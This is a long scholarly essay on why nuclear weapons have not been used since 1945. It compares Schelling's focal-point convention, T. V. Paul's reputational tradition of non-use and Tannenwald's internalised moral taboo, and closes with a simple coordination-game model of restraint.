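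The history of Plowshare makes this argument look less decisive. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives* (Pell, 2023) describes a programme that largely failed to achieve its own aims. The gas experiments cost more than $80 million, but radioactive contamination kept the companies from selling the gas, and the public was hostile. A government commission found that nuclear excavation was not a feasible way to build a canal across Central America. The Soviet Union continued its own experiments until 1989, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in those years. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons may be sturdier than Schelling feared, at least when peaceful explosions are mostly underground and far from any war.

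Peaceful nuclear explosions blurred the line between having a bomb and not having one. *More on nuclear treaties* (Gilinsky, 2024) notes that states without nuclear weapons insisted on access to the benefits of such explosions when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that India called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful.

Schelling's purest example is a plan from the 1970s to generate electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and collecting the steam. He called it an ecologically clean source of energy, yet he saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject it unanimously and without argument. As far as he could tell, they thought even good nuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way. This is one man's impression, and some of them may have had unstated doubts about safety or cost.

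Schelling also supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty because he thought ratification by nearly 200 countries would strengthen the convention against using nuclear weapons, even though the treaty deals only with testing. He had never heard either side make this argument in the debate over the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. Strategists may have cared more than senators did about protecting the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

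### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

The game theorist Barry O'Neill has studied why clear lines have this effect. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, he starts from the puzzle that states seek prestige by acquiring weapons they are not supposed to use. In his terms, a country has a reputation for an achievement if others think it has succeeded, but it has prestige only if each of them also thinks that the rest think so. When an achievement is all or nothing, such as reaching the moon or exploding a nuclear device, everyone can see that everyone else has noticed, whereas nobody can be sure what everyone else makes of an achievement that is a matter of degree, such as raising literacy.

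O'Neill argues that the same clarity supports the taboo. For practical purposes, no weapon is semi-nuclear, so two enemies can each be confident that the other sees the same stopping point. He contrasts this with the bombing of civilians in the Second World War, where a norm that was strong at the start soon broke down. The ban on gas held among many of the same governments in that war, which fits his argument. But they may also have expected to gain more from bombing cities than from using gas, and two cases are too few to show whether the gas ban held because its line was clearer or because governments were less tempted to cross it.

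O'Neill's argument implies that by stressing how special nuclear weapons are, a government may strengthen the restraint on using them but also make them more attractive to own. He nonetheless advised the United States to avoid categories like the Bush administration's 2002 "New Triad," which grouped nuclear and conventional weapons together.

### Is Schelling a rationalist?

Schelling is hard to place because he called the same thing a taboo, a tradition and a convention. His early work is clearly rationalist. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he wrote that the rationale behind limits in war was "legalistic and casuistic, not legal, moral, or physical". He acknowledged a worldwide revulsion against nuclear weapons as a political fact, but he thought a limit got its authority from each side's expectations about the other. He also explained how to weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional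 weapons, for readers who considered it a nuisance, which someone who thought nuclear use simply wrong would be unlikely to do.

By 2005 Schelling was writing of a "curse" on nuclear weapons and an "abhorrence" of them. He quoted with approval the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who hoped that Hiroshima was acquiring the force of a religious event. Yet he still called the inhibition against using the weapons an asset and asked whether it served American interests. He probably thought that governments should keep the line because it served their interests, and that moral feeling could help explain why people saw a line there at all. Horror at Hiroshima could have made nuclear weapons stand out, and self-interest could then have kept governments from using them.

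The difference between a convention and a taboo matters if expectations change. A state that follows a convention has reason to stop once it no longer expects others to comply, while a state that has absorbed a taboo would still hold back. Schelling's remark that Soviet nuclear use in Afghanistan "wouldn't even have been thought of" sounds more like a description of a taboo, because a government weighing the value of a convention has to think about breaking it. But he inferred this from the absence of public discussion, not from Soviet records.

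### Where restraint settles and why anyone wants it

The idea of a focal point explains which limit enemies will settle on better than it explains why they want a limit at all. Schelling conceded much of this, saying that his analysis gave no new sense of how likely enemies were to reach a tacit agreement, only a better idea of "where to look for the terms". His prize exercise also allowed people to write "no limits at all", which is as simple as "no nuclear weapons", so simplicity cannot explain why governments have settled on "no nuclear weapons" instead.

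The reply is that the motive for restraint comes chiefly from the fear that a war will grow until it destroys both sides, but that a clear line can still decide whether restraint succeeds. In the puzzle with the two commanders, everyone had the same reason to avoid a battle, but those who ignored the river almost always ended up in one. Two governments that wanted to keep a nuclear war small could fail in the same way.

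This reply works best when both sides can escalate. Argentina had no nuclear weapons in 1982, so it had none to hold back in return for British restraint. If a tacit bargain restrained Britain, it must have been with states outside the war, and breaking it would have harmed Britain's later dealings with them.

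## Reputation and precedent as costs to the user

States outside a war can punish a government for using a nuclear weapon even when its victim cannot. The political scientist T. V. Paul bases his explanation of non-use on such penalties, most fully in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) and in summary in *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), an article in the *Review of International Studies*. In his account, leaders practise self-deterrence because they come to understand how horrific a nuclear attack would be and expect that a government that carried one out would lose its good reputation. As governments hold back in successive crises, restraint becomes a tradition that partly constrains later leaders.

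Paul gives the tradition only "partial credit", and only for the absence of nuclear attacks on states without nuclear weapons. His account has one advantage over Schelling's, which is that leaders could fear for their reputation from the start, whereas a convention needs time to form. On 30 November 1950 President Truman told reporters that the bomb was under active consideration in Korea and that field commanders would decide whether to use it. This was untrue, as *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) points out, but the reaction was immediate and hostile, and the remark brought the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, to Washington. The reaction to this careless answer gave Truman some idea of how much a real strike would damage his reputation.

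### Esteem and resolve

Scholars of deterrence usually use "reputation" to mean a reputation for resolve, which a state has if others believe it will carry out its threats. A reviewer in *Contemporary Security Policy* noted that Paul's book is more concerned with esteem, meaning whether others accept and support a state. In the reviewer's reading, the leaders Paul studied worried less about violating a moral taboo than about antagonising audiences, above all other states.

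The same act can strengthen one kind of reputation and damage the other. A nuclear strike on North Vietnam might have convinced the world that the United States would stop at nothing, and also that it was a state to avoid. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, concedes that defeat in Vietnam and Afghanistan arguably damaged American and Soviet credibility, but adds that both superpowers were competing for the allegiance of smaller states and that nuclear use would have made it harder to win. Esteem therefore had practical value, though it is hard to say how much it mattered in either war, since Paul also thinks that fear of a wider superpower conflict may have been a key reason for restraint.

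### Precedent

Using a nuclear weapon could also make others more likely to use one later. This argument is often associated with Scott Sagan, and Paul made a version of it in 1995. Paul acknowledged that a strike might bring quick benefits if it forced a non-nuclear enemy to give up its aims. But other nuclear states could then point to it to justify their own strikes. Many states that had renounced the weapons might also decide, after seeing how useful they were, that they needed their own.

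Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a strike would bring a gain of 1 and that losing the country's main cities would be a loss of 1,000. If using the weapon now raised the yearly chance of losing those cities by one in a thousand, it would add an expected loss of 1 every year. A leader who cares about the next twenty years would weigh the gain of 1 against a loss of about 20, while one who cares only about the next month would count a loss of about 0.08 and strike, unless something else prevented it.

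Using nuclear weapons would set a worse precedent if the user went unpunished. Paul worried most about a breach "without adverse consequences to the transgressor", because it would show other governments that they could get away with one too. If the world punished the first user severely, they might conclude that they would be punished as well. So a government has more reason to fear imitators if it expects to escape punishment.

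Survey experiments suggest that arguments about precedent can persuade people, but a government desperate enough to use a nuclear weapon may not need an example to follow. The precedent would probably matter more to governments that could do without nuclear weapons but might come to see them as a normal option. It would also harm every country, while the user would count only the harm to itself. A state with strong conventional forces has the most to lose if wars become nuclear, which may be one reason the argument has appealed to Americans.

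### Who would make the user pay?

Allies can object before a strike, as Attlee did, and refuse support after one. Paul also points out that fallout crosses borders, so it might harm neighbours that were neutral or even allied with the attacker. In a regional war, a superpower could step in to stop a smaller nuclear state. Paul thinks leaders also fear becoming political pariahs at home and abroad, and being remembered as villains.

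The domestic public may be the least reliable of these audiences. Paul's *Taboo or tradition?* cites a *Washington Post*–ABC News poll from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which six in ten Americans found a nuclear response acceptable if Saddam Hussein ordered chemical or biological attacks on American troops. It also cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who found that leaders of democracies face little or no penalty for inflicting mass harm on civilians in a costly or protracted war. According to Downes, voters are far more likely to turn against a war because it looks unwinnable than because it kills many civilians. A president in such a war might even expect the public to reward a nuclear strike that seemed likely to end it.

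### What Egypt and Argentina expected

If nuclear states deter themselves, weaker states may notice and take advantage. Paul counted ten significant wars between nuclear states and non-nuclear adversaries from 1950 to 1991, and found that the non-nuclear side began attacks in five of them. He looked closely at two, Egypt's attack on Israeli forces in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982.

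By one account Israel had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons in 1973, and its leaders had hinted at them in public. President Sadat's government planned a short war within 20 miles of the Suez Canal, which it hoped would draw the superpowers into the dispute. It reasoned that Israel would not use nuclear weapons to keep the occupied Sinai as long as Tel Aviv and the Israeli heartland were safe. Some senior Egyptians had wanted Soviet nuclear weapons on Egyptian soil, or at least a Soviet guarantee. The Soviet Union refused and Egypt attacked anyway, which suggests that its confidence did not rest on a nuclear patron, although it did expect the United States to restrain Israel.

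The Argentine junta considered and dismissed the possibility of a British nuclear strike. Its members thought that Britain would anger the world by breaking the taboo, and that the superpowers would prevent a strike. Paul's theory predicts this kind of reasoning, but his source is an interview he conducted in Buenos Aires in 1990, eight years after the war. The junta's diplomats had also told it to expect broken relations and sanctions, not a military response, so it had little reason to think much about nuclear weapons before it invaded.

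Egypt and Argentina both took reassurance from the limited scope of their attacks. Even a leader with no concern for reputation might think it absurd to destroy a city over the Falklands. The two cases are decent evidence that weaker states expected restraint, but they are much less useful for explaining why Israel and Britain showed it. Egypt may also have been too confident, since Israel reportedly put its nuclear forces on alert during the 1973 war.

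Paul also draws on Daniel Geller's study of 393 international confrontations between 1946 and 1976. Geller found that a state's nuclear weapons did not appear to keep non-nuclear opponents from escalating. This fits self-deterrence, but the study covers only confrontations that took place, so it leaves out any that nuclear weapons deterred states from starting.

### How states react to nuclear threats

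No government since 1945 has faced the consequences of using a nuclear weapon, so researchers study reactions to lesser offences. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research has a project on how states respond to nuclear threats. It chose to present preliminary results at *Nuclear threats are inadmissible* (2026), a side event at the first review conference of the TPNW, the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

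The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (2026) analysed what member states said at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings between 2010 and 2024, and interviewed delegates. Mentions of nuclear use and threats rose sharply around the time the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was negotiated in 2017, and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Aversion to nuclear use was fairly universal, but states disagreed about what the "nuclear taboo" was, often according to whether they relied on nuclear deterrence, their own or an ally's. Some took it to forbid any use, and sometimes even possession, while others used the term only for the record of non-use since 1945. Many wanted it to cover threats as well but could not agree on what counts as a threat.

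Governments have also condemned nuclear threats collectively. According to the European Leadership Network, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty condemned specific threats by a fellow member for the first time at their 2022 review conference, though they failed to agree on language about threats in general. Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further in June 2022, condemning all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit. The leaders of the G20, which includes several nuclear states, called both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them "inadmissible" in 2022 and 2023. The Arms Control Association welcomes that language but criticises the United States for treating Russia's threats as irresponsible and its own nuclear signals as defensive.

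So there is an audience that disapproves, as Paul's account requires. But governments can condemn a threat without giving up much, and many of those that condemned Russia's threats were also condemning its invasion. Some of them depend on American nuclear protection and have reason to judge an American threat more leniently than a Russian one. The penalty for nuclear use would probably vary in the same way, because the user's friends would look for ways to excuse it while its enemies tried to rally other states against it.

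### Taboo or tradition?

In 1995 Paul still used the word "taboo", though in what he called a "figurative and loose sense". He quoted a 1942 sociological study in which a taboo permits no reflection, reasoning or discussion, and admitted that this strict definition might not fit nuclear weapons. By 2010, in *Taboo or tradition?*, he thought the mismatch was serious, because taboos by their nature forbid people to discuss breaking them, whereas nuclear states have strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances and have considered it in many crises. He saw much merit in Tannenwald's case studies but thought it "far-fetched" to explain non-use largely by a taboo, though she does not claim that the taboo explains that much.

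In Tannenwald's view, a nuclear taboo can exist even while officials discuss using the weapons. Tannenwald (2005) argued in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that some American decision-makers had once found it plausible to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield in limited wars, or to threaten their use directly to deter a conventional attack, but that both had since become "practically unthinkable policy options". She looks for a taboo in which options officials still take seriously, and a military plan is weak evidence that they take an option seriously. Her taboo also applies to first use, so plans for retaliation do not conflict with it.

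Nuclear states have plans for first use, which conflict with a strict taboo. President Biden's 2022 nuclear policy, for example, kept the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear threats in extreme circumstances. Paul is right that people do not treat a strict taboo this way. But Tannenwald grants that the prohibition is not fully robust, so she and Paul disagree mostly about how much pressure it would take to break it.

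### Why does the audience disapprove?

Using nuclear weapons damages a government's reputation only if others object to their use. Paul's explanation therefore assumes that others already object, and if their objection is moral, his explanation relies partly on the normative account.

Some objections are purely self-interested. A neighbour may fear fallout, and an ally may fear being dragged into a nuclear war. Paul can also say that people object to the sheer destruction, which is his starting point. But the United States inflicted enormous destruction on Vietnam with conventional bombs, despite any damage to its reputation. Paul accepts that a long conventional war can do similar damage, but says people perceive it differently. He suggests that a large city may barely notice fifty separate road deaths in a day but would be shocked by one accident that killed twenty-five people.

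This explains horror at the sudden destruction of a city, but not why anyone would object to Schelling's example of a nuclear depth charge used against a submarine far from land. People who object to that must either fear what it would lead to or think the weapon itself is wrong, and the second view is close to what Tannenwald means by a taboo.

Paul borrows from the normative account and was fairly open about it. In 1995 he called his explanation normative and said that norms enter into leaders' calculations of cost and benefit. The *Contemporary Security Policy* reviewer of his 2009 book described the tradition it presents as "a social norm based on calculation of interest". This mixture is coherent if the audience has the moral feeling and the leader does the calculating, as may have been the case with Eisenhower over Korea. Restraint could then weaken even if the leader's own views stayed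 the same, because the audience had become more tolerant of nuclear use or the leader no longer needed its support.

Paul accepts this fragility, arguing in *Taboo or tradition?* that nuclear states can alter the tradition if material and political circumstances compel them to, because it is not a strict taboo. In 1995 he thought nuclear use was possible if a state lost a large part of its territory, or if its leaders wanted to end a war before the enemy destroyed their forces. He also worried about states and armed forces that had not fully absorbed the tradition. By 2010 he thought the outlook was poor, because the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions for nuclear use to include prevention and pre-emption.

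None of the four has used a nuclear weapon since. The hardest test probably came in the autumn of 2022, when Russia faced a devastating loss around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that nuclear risk was then more salient than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Russia gave up the city without using a nuclear weapon. But Kherson, like the Sinai in 1973, was occupied land, and losing it did not threaten the nuclear-armed state's survival.

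## The taboo as an internalised moral norm

Paul's explanation depends on an audience that objects to nuclear use. Tannenwald tries to explain where that objection came from and how it reached decision-makers. In a 1999 article, she analysed how the taboo affected American choices in war. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* she traced its origins, and her 2007 book combines the two analyses. She concentrates on the United States because it has considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other country and has steadily resisted a legal ban on first use.

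Tannenwald argues that the rule against using nuclear weapons has many of the features anthropologists associate with taboos, including the expectation that breaking it would have terrible or unknowable consequences. But unlike most taboos, it allows some states to own the weapons and prepare to use them.

She answers that a taboo also depends on what people believe. Officials were already using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use. She quotes the sociologists William and Dorothy Thomas, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Their point explains why Dulles had to plan around a distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons that he considered false, but it doesn't settle whether he faced a moral rule or just inconvenient public opinion.

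### Three effects

Tannenwald's 1999 article distinguishes three effects of the taboo. The simplest is the regulative effect, where a norm limits something people might otherwise do, as when Dulles told colleagues in 1953 that the United States could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion". Rationalists can easily accept this effect because the norm works like any other drawback of using the weapon.

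A norm can also define categories and identities, much as the rules of chess create the game. Tannenwald calls this a constitutive effect. She argues that the taboo helped to create the category of "weapons of mass destruction" and became part of what it means to be a civilised state. When asked about using small nuclear weapons during the 1991 Gulf War, the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly answered, "we just don't do things like that". The French president, François Mitterrand, called nuclear use a resort to "barbarian methods". The coalition expected to win with conventional weapons, so neither man was giving up much by saying this, but both were describing what kind of country uses nuclear weapons rather than what it would gain.

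The third effect is permissive. By concentrating disapproval on nuclear weapons, the taboo may protect other weapons from scrutiny. In the same war the coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. It also bombed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died from disease and from lack of food, clean water and medical care. Tannenwald thinks these methods attracted less criticism because they were not nuclear. This is plausible but hard to show, because nobody knows how much criticism they would have attracted without the taboo.

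### How the stigma formed

There was no taboo in 1945. About 86 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings shortly after the war, and most officials saw them as a continuation of the bombing of cities. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people. Tannenwald notes that Truman at first justified the atomic attacks as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities, and only in October argued that they had saved American lives.

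The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he gave control of the bombs to a civilian agency instead of the armed forces. He later defended that decision by saying that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

Governments could regard the new weapon as a bigger version of the bombs that had burned Tokyo, or as something like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War and kept off the battlefield in the Second. The comparison with gas worried American officials. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department ran a publicity campaign to play them down.

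The United Nations encouraged people to compare nuclear weapons with poison gas. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission put atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons into a single category, separate from conventional arms. Tannenwald uses this history to answer Schelling, arguing that focal points depend on context and that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons before anyone could converge on it. Schelling can reply that the line lasted because it was so simple, regardless of who drew it.

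The public stayed fairly quiet until the 1950s. In 1950 a communist-led peace council organised the Stockholm petition against nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald reports that 500 million people signed it. A broader movement followed the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Radioactive strontium-90, which can cause cancer, had already turned up in animal bones and milk products. Scientists, churches, housewives and students marched, petitioned and sailed boats into test zones, and the physician Albert Schweitzer appealed on the radio for an end to testing. Tannenwald argues that the movement made people see the bomb as something more insidious than a large explosive, closer to a chemical or biological weapon. By the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that they opposed using the bomb first.

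Fear of fallout differs from a moral objection to bombing foreigners. A parent worried about strontium in milk wants testing to end, but may have no view about a nuclear strike on a distant army. Tannenwald accepts that public opposition mixed self-interested fear with horror and moral condemnation. The antinuclear movement probably needed the fear to win a large audience for its moral case.

In April 1953 the US State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" on atomic weapons. The Eisenhower administration tried to make small ones ordinary by building them into military planning, and Dulles argued in speeches and articles that they need not cause vast destruction. Officials also watched peace groups and withheld information about radiation. By 1958 the campaign had failed. Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the administration's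 policy of massive retaliation. The campaign is good evidence that the stigma existed, since the government is unlikely to have spent years trying to remove a stigma it had not noticed.

The taboo gained acceptance in the 1960s, for mixed reasons. After the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers wanted agreements that made nuclear war less likely. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the defence secretary and secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, personally objected to using nuclear weapons and quietly favoured never using them first. At the UN, non-aligned countries had enough votes from 1961 to pass resolutions that called for a ban on nuclear use and compared such use to crimes against humanity. American officials felt obliged to show progress on arms control, though some supported concessions partly to avoid a formal pledge against first use.

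New institutions also gave some officials a professional interest in restraint. The United States created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. In the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency wanted the definition of a nuclear weapon to cover every nuclear explosion, while the Atomic Energy Commission wanted an exception for its civil engineering projects.

Tannenwald does not think the taboo was inevitable. If Eisenhower had been president before Truman, she writes, it might have developed quite differently or not at all. A review of her book quotes her as calling the taboo the result of "muddling through" rather than deliberate design. Americans' view of the 1945 bombings also changed, and by 1994 only slightly more than half approved of them.

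### From pressure to belief

Leaders have internalised a rule when they follow it for its own sake, even if breaking it would benefit them or nobody would find out. Tannenwald adapts an account of how this happens from the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink. Leaders at first comply because they would lose support by defying the norm. They then have to defend their conduct in moral terms, and can become bound by their own arguments. The superpowers entered disarmament talks partly for show, but the talks helped to spread the idea that nuclear weapons were illegitimate. Eventually laws, agencies and habits support the norm, and new officials grow up with it.

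Each stage should leave different evidence. A leader who is only responding to outside pressure will describe the taboo as other people's opinion and look for ways around it, as Eisenhower and Dulles did. One who has internalised it will say that nuclear use is wrong, or that "we" do not do such things. Tannenwald also looks at who had to justify their position. In 1945 it was the few officials who had doubts about using the bomb, but by the Vietnam War it was anyone who wanted even to study the option.

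A secret strike would be the clearest test of whether a leader has internalised the taboo, because nobody else would know to condemn it. Tannenwald applies this test to President Nixon, who bombed Cambodia in secret. She sees little reason to think that he would have refrained from using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam if he could have hidden that too. In her view Nixon had not internalised the taboo, although McNamara and Rusk had before him. The taboo can therefore weaken in a country when its leaders change, even if its institutions and public opinion stay the same.

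The deepest stage is the hardest to observe. If officials take non-use completely for granted, they have no reason to mention it, so the records will contain no discussion of it. The same could happen if nuclear weapons had no military use in the conflict. This absence therefore supports Tannenwald's argument only where there is separate evidence that the weapons would have been useful.

There is less evidence from other countries. Tannenwald expects some states to observe the taboo out of conviction and others only to avoid offending those that do. She cites the historian Avner Cohen, who argues that Israeli leaders in 1967 and 1973 felt a "double sense of prohibition", from the global norm and from their own moral code. She interprets the Soviet Union's conventional build-up as a way to avoid having to start a nuclear exchange, but is confident only that Soviet restraint reflected prudence.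 She also grants that the United States may be an easy case for her theory, because its leaders answer to public opinion.

### The weapon and its victims

Goddard and Larkin distinguish two moral objections to nuclear weapons. One is a stigma on the weapon itself, and the other is noncombatant immunity, the rule that armies may not deliberately attack civilians and must keep any harm to them in proportion to the military aim. Both apply to a nuclear attack on a city. Schelling's nuclear depth charge might kill no civilians, so only the stigma applies to it. Burning a city with conventional bombs violates only noncombatant immunity.

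The stigma against a weapon need not depend on how many people it kills, as the history of chemical weapons shows. After the First World War, supporters of gas argued that it killed fewer people than high explosives, but its association with poison helped to make it illegitimate. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, conclude that deterrence alone cannot explain why states refrained from using either chemical or nuclear weapons.

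The nuclear stigma probably grew out of noncombatant immunity and then became partly independent of it. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald writes that the core of the stigma is the belief that killing the innocent and causing excessive destruction are wrong. In the 1950s, people disagreed about how to apply that belief. Dulles relied on the traditional military view that a weapon is morally neutral and only the way it is used matters, which would permit a small nuclear strike on an army. The anti-nuclear movement wanted to rule out the weapon altogether, and its view eventually prevailed over his.

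Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, found that the stigma against nuclear weapons held even when the damage would be conventional. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles, with only conventional effects on the target. The planners unanimously opposed the idea, even when the explosion would take place in the United States. Noncombatant immunity cannot explain their reaction, but Schelling's firebreak can, because they may have wanted to keep a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons without thinking the weapon evil.

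The neutron bomb raises a similar doubt. Tannenwald says the uproar over it cannot be explained without a strengthening taboo, and cites the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, who thought the weapon met the requirements of just war theory in principle. But Hoffmann attributed its rejection to fear of blurring the line between conventional and nuclear war, which is also Schelling's explanation.

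### Can a taboo have exceptions?

The political scientist Harald Müller, who contributed to the scholarly forum *Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons in World Politics* (2021), argues that a norm that allows any exceptions is not a taboo. Goddard and Larkin quote him as writing that a taboo "prohibits something in absolute terms". Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery disagree. They argue that most of us accept killing in self-defence despite the taboo on killing people, and that a state that fears for its survival might likewise find nuclear use acceptable while still believing in the taboo.

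Müller's definition is hard to evade, which matters because a leader who is losing a war can easily believe that his own case is the exception. But it is open to Paul's objection, because states that plan for first use cannot have a taboo in so strict a sense. Müller has himself used the word "taboo" for a presumption, which strong enough reasons can overcome. In *Daedalus*, Müller and Wunderlich (2020) described "a strong presumption that nuclear use should be avoided", which had grown into an informal norm that decision-makers had internalised. They called it the "nuclear taboo", in quotation marks.

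The conditional reading fits actual policy better, but if every nuclear strike could count as a justified exception, no behaviour would be evidence against the taboo. It would also be hard to tell a taboo from a large disadvantage that a larger benefit can outweigh. Carpenter and Montgomery's comparison suggests a way to distinguish the two. Self-defence excuses killing because it appeals to another moral claim, which a payment for killing does not, however large. A conditional taboo would likewise allow nuclear use to save a nation but not to shorten a war with less effort. But national survival is also a state's greatest interest, so a leader who used nuclear weapons to preserve the country would fit both a moral account and a purely self-interested one.

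Tannenwald stands between the two positions. She says the word "taboo" suggests absoluteness, and that the norm became somewhat absolute only gradually. In her view, prohibitions of this kind work mainly by raising the standard for a legitimate exception. For nuclear weapons, the exception became use as a "last resort", and the meaning of that phrase has changed over time.

### Norms as arguments

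Müller and his critics both treat the taboo as a rule whose strength scholars can estimate. Much recent research on norms instead starts with norm contestation, in which people argue over what a norm means and which of several norms applies. A president may feel bound by the rule against nuclear use and also by a duty to protect the country. Neither determines his choice until someone persuades him, or his public, that it matters more.

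Goddard and Larkin describe two ways to win such an argument. The first is to convince the audience. When the US Air Force and Navy fought over military strategy before Congress in 1949, each appealed to moral principles, including the protection of civilians and the right to retaliate in self-defence. The second is to make an opponent's position look too shameful to defend. The Nuclear Freeze movement tried to do so in the 1980s by publicising vivid descriptions of the consequences of President Reagan's plans for fighting a nuclear war. The speakers do not have to be sincere for this to work.

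A norm can change without anybody openly rejecting it, if people use other accepted norms to justify what it condemns. Goddard and Larkin cite research on assassination, which many governments had treated as illegitimate. Once drones could strike individuals with little risk to the attacker, supporters of "targeted killing" defended it as self-defence that spared civilians.

If the taboo is open to contestation, disagreement over Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 may strengthen it, whereas the threats look like erosion if the norm is a fixed constraint. VCDNP's *International Norms, Nuclear Taboo, and the Risk of Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports Tannenwald's concern that the threats, and all the discussion of how Russia might carry them out, could make nuclear use seem normal. She also thought the strong international response was crucial for reinforcing the taboo. World Politics Review's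 *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* goes further, as its title suggests. Governments that have to explain why a threat is unacceptable may end up with a firmer norm than those that never discuss it.

This approach predicts little. Goddard and Larkin acknowledge that the link between norms and outcomes is indeterminate, because it depends on who wins the argument. Contestation is therefore more useful for explaining how the taboo might change than why nuclear weapons have not been used for eight decades. The idea is also less new than it can appear, since Price and Tannenwald had already called such taboos "contested norms-in-process" in 1996.

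### Does moral language hide interests?

Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, suspect that states adopt moral language when it suits them. One version of this objection is that powerful states create norms for their own benefit. Tannenwald answers that the United States, the most powerful state, spent the taboo's early years trying to destroy it. But the Soviet Union was also powerful, and it regularly proposed a ban on nuclear use in the 1940s and 1950s. A ban would have hurt the United States more, because Soviet conventional forces were larger than the West's. Tannenwald accepts that this helped the taboo to spread, but replies that Soviet propaganda worked because it matched what Western activists and many developing countries already thought. Soviet interests don't explain why so many people outside Moscow's control agreed with it.

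Tannenwald's best evidence that moral statements were more than empty talk comes from private meetings and from officials who disliked the taboo. Alexander Haig, who helped to plan Nixon's war in Vietnam, later wrote that the moral argument against nuclear weapons had taken on "the force of religious belief", and he feared that it would undermine deterrence. Such officials had no reason to flatter the taboo, but they did have reason to exaggerate its influence. Generals who had wanted to use nuclear weapons in Korea blamed moral squeamishness when their advice was rejected, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had military objections, including a small stockpile and a shortage of good targets.

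Scott Sagan offers a milder version, in which prudence and concern about precedent explain non-use better than an internalised taboo. Tannenwald replies that the people involved spoke of obligation as well as risk. She adds that apparently practical reasons can have moral causes. For example, American forces were poorly prepared for nuclear war on the battlefield in 1950 partly because Truman had been reluctant to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. This is a fair point, but someone who took it too far could attribute any practical obstacle to the taboo.

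Tannenwald also argues that her explanation is better because it captures more of the evidence and leaves room for material interests, while a purely materialist one leaves no room for norms. This comparison favours her because an explanation that can draw on both kinds of cause will always fit at least as well as one limited to a single kind. Paul's explanation, which combines calculating leaders with a disapproving audience, is a stronger alternative. To show that hers is better, she needs leaders who refused to use nuclear weapons because of their own moral objections. McNamara and Rusk are her best candidates, but some of their plainest moral statements come from memoirs and a conference held decades later, when they risked nothing by condemning nuclear weapons.

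## A simple model of the two accounts and where their predictions part

A government that keeps a tradition of non-use and one that holds a taboo mostly behave alike, because neither uses its nuclear weapons. A simple game shows how non-use can sustain itself without any moral feeling, and adding up what each government would lose by a strike shows when the two would act differently. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

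### Non-use as a coordination game

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, each sometimes fight wars and choose whether to use nuclear weapons in them. In each pair of payoffs, A's comes first.

| | B abstains | B uses |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A uses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best when neither uses the weapons. A state that uses them alone wins some advantage but has to live in a more dangerous world, so it gets 3 instead of 4.

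If A is sure B will abstain, A should abstain too, because 4 is better than 3. If A is sure B will use the weapons, A should also use them, because 1 is better than 0. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B abstaining. A's expected payoff is 4*q* from abstaining and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from using the weapons, so abstaining is better only when *q* is above one half.

General restraint and general use are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. A and B both prefer general restraint, but if each expects the other to use nuclear weapons, neither can bring about restraint by itself.

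The cut-off rises with the payoff from being the only user. If that payoff is *t* instead of 3, a state should abstain when *q* is above 1/(5 − *t*). At *t* = 3.5, A should abstain only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. When *t* is above 4, A does better by using nuclear weapons even if it is certain that B will abstain.

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis, building on Schelling's work, used games like this to define a convention. *Convention for One* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his definition requires that everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers that everyone conform as long as nearly everyone else does. People must also have roughly the same preferences, and all of this must be common knowledge. Finally, there must be an alternative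 that could have been the convention instead, as countries that drive on the right could have driven on the left.

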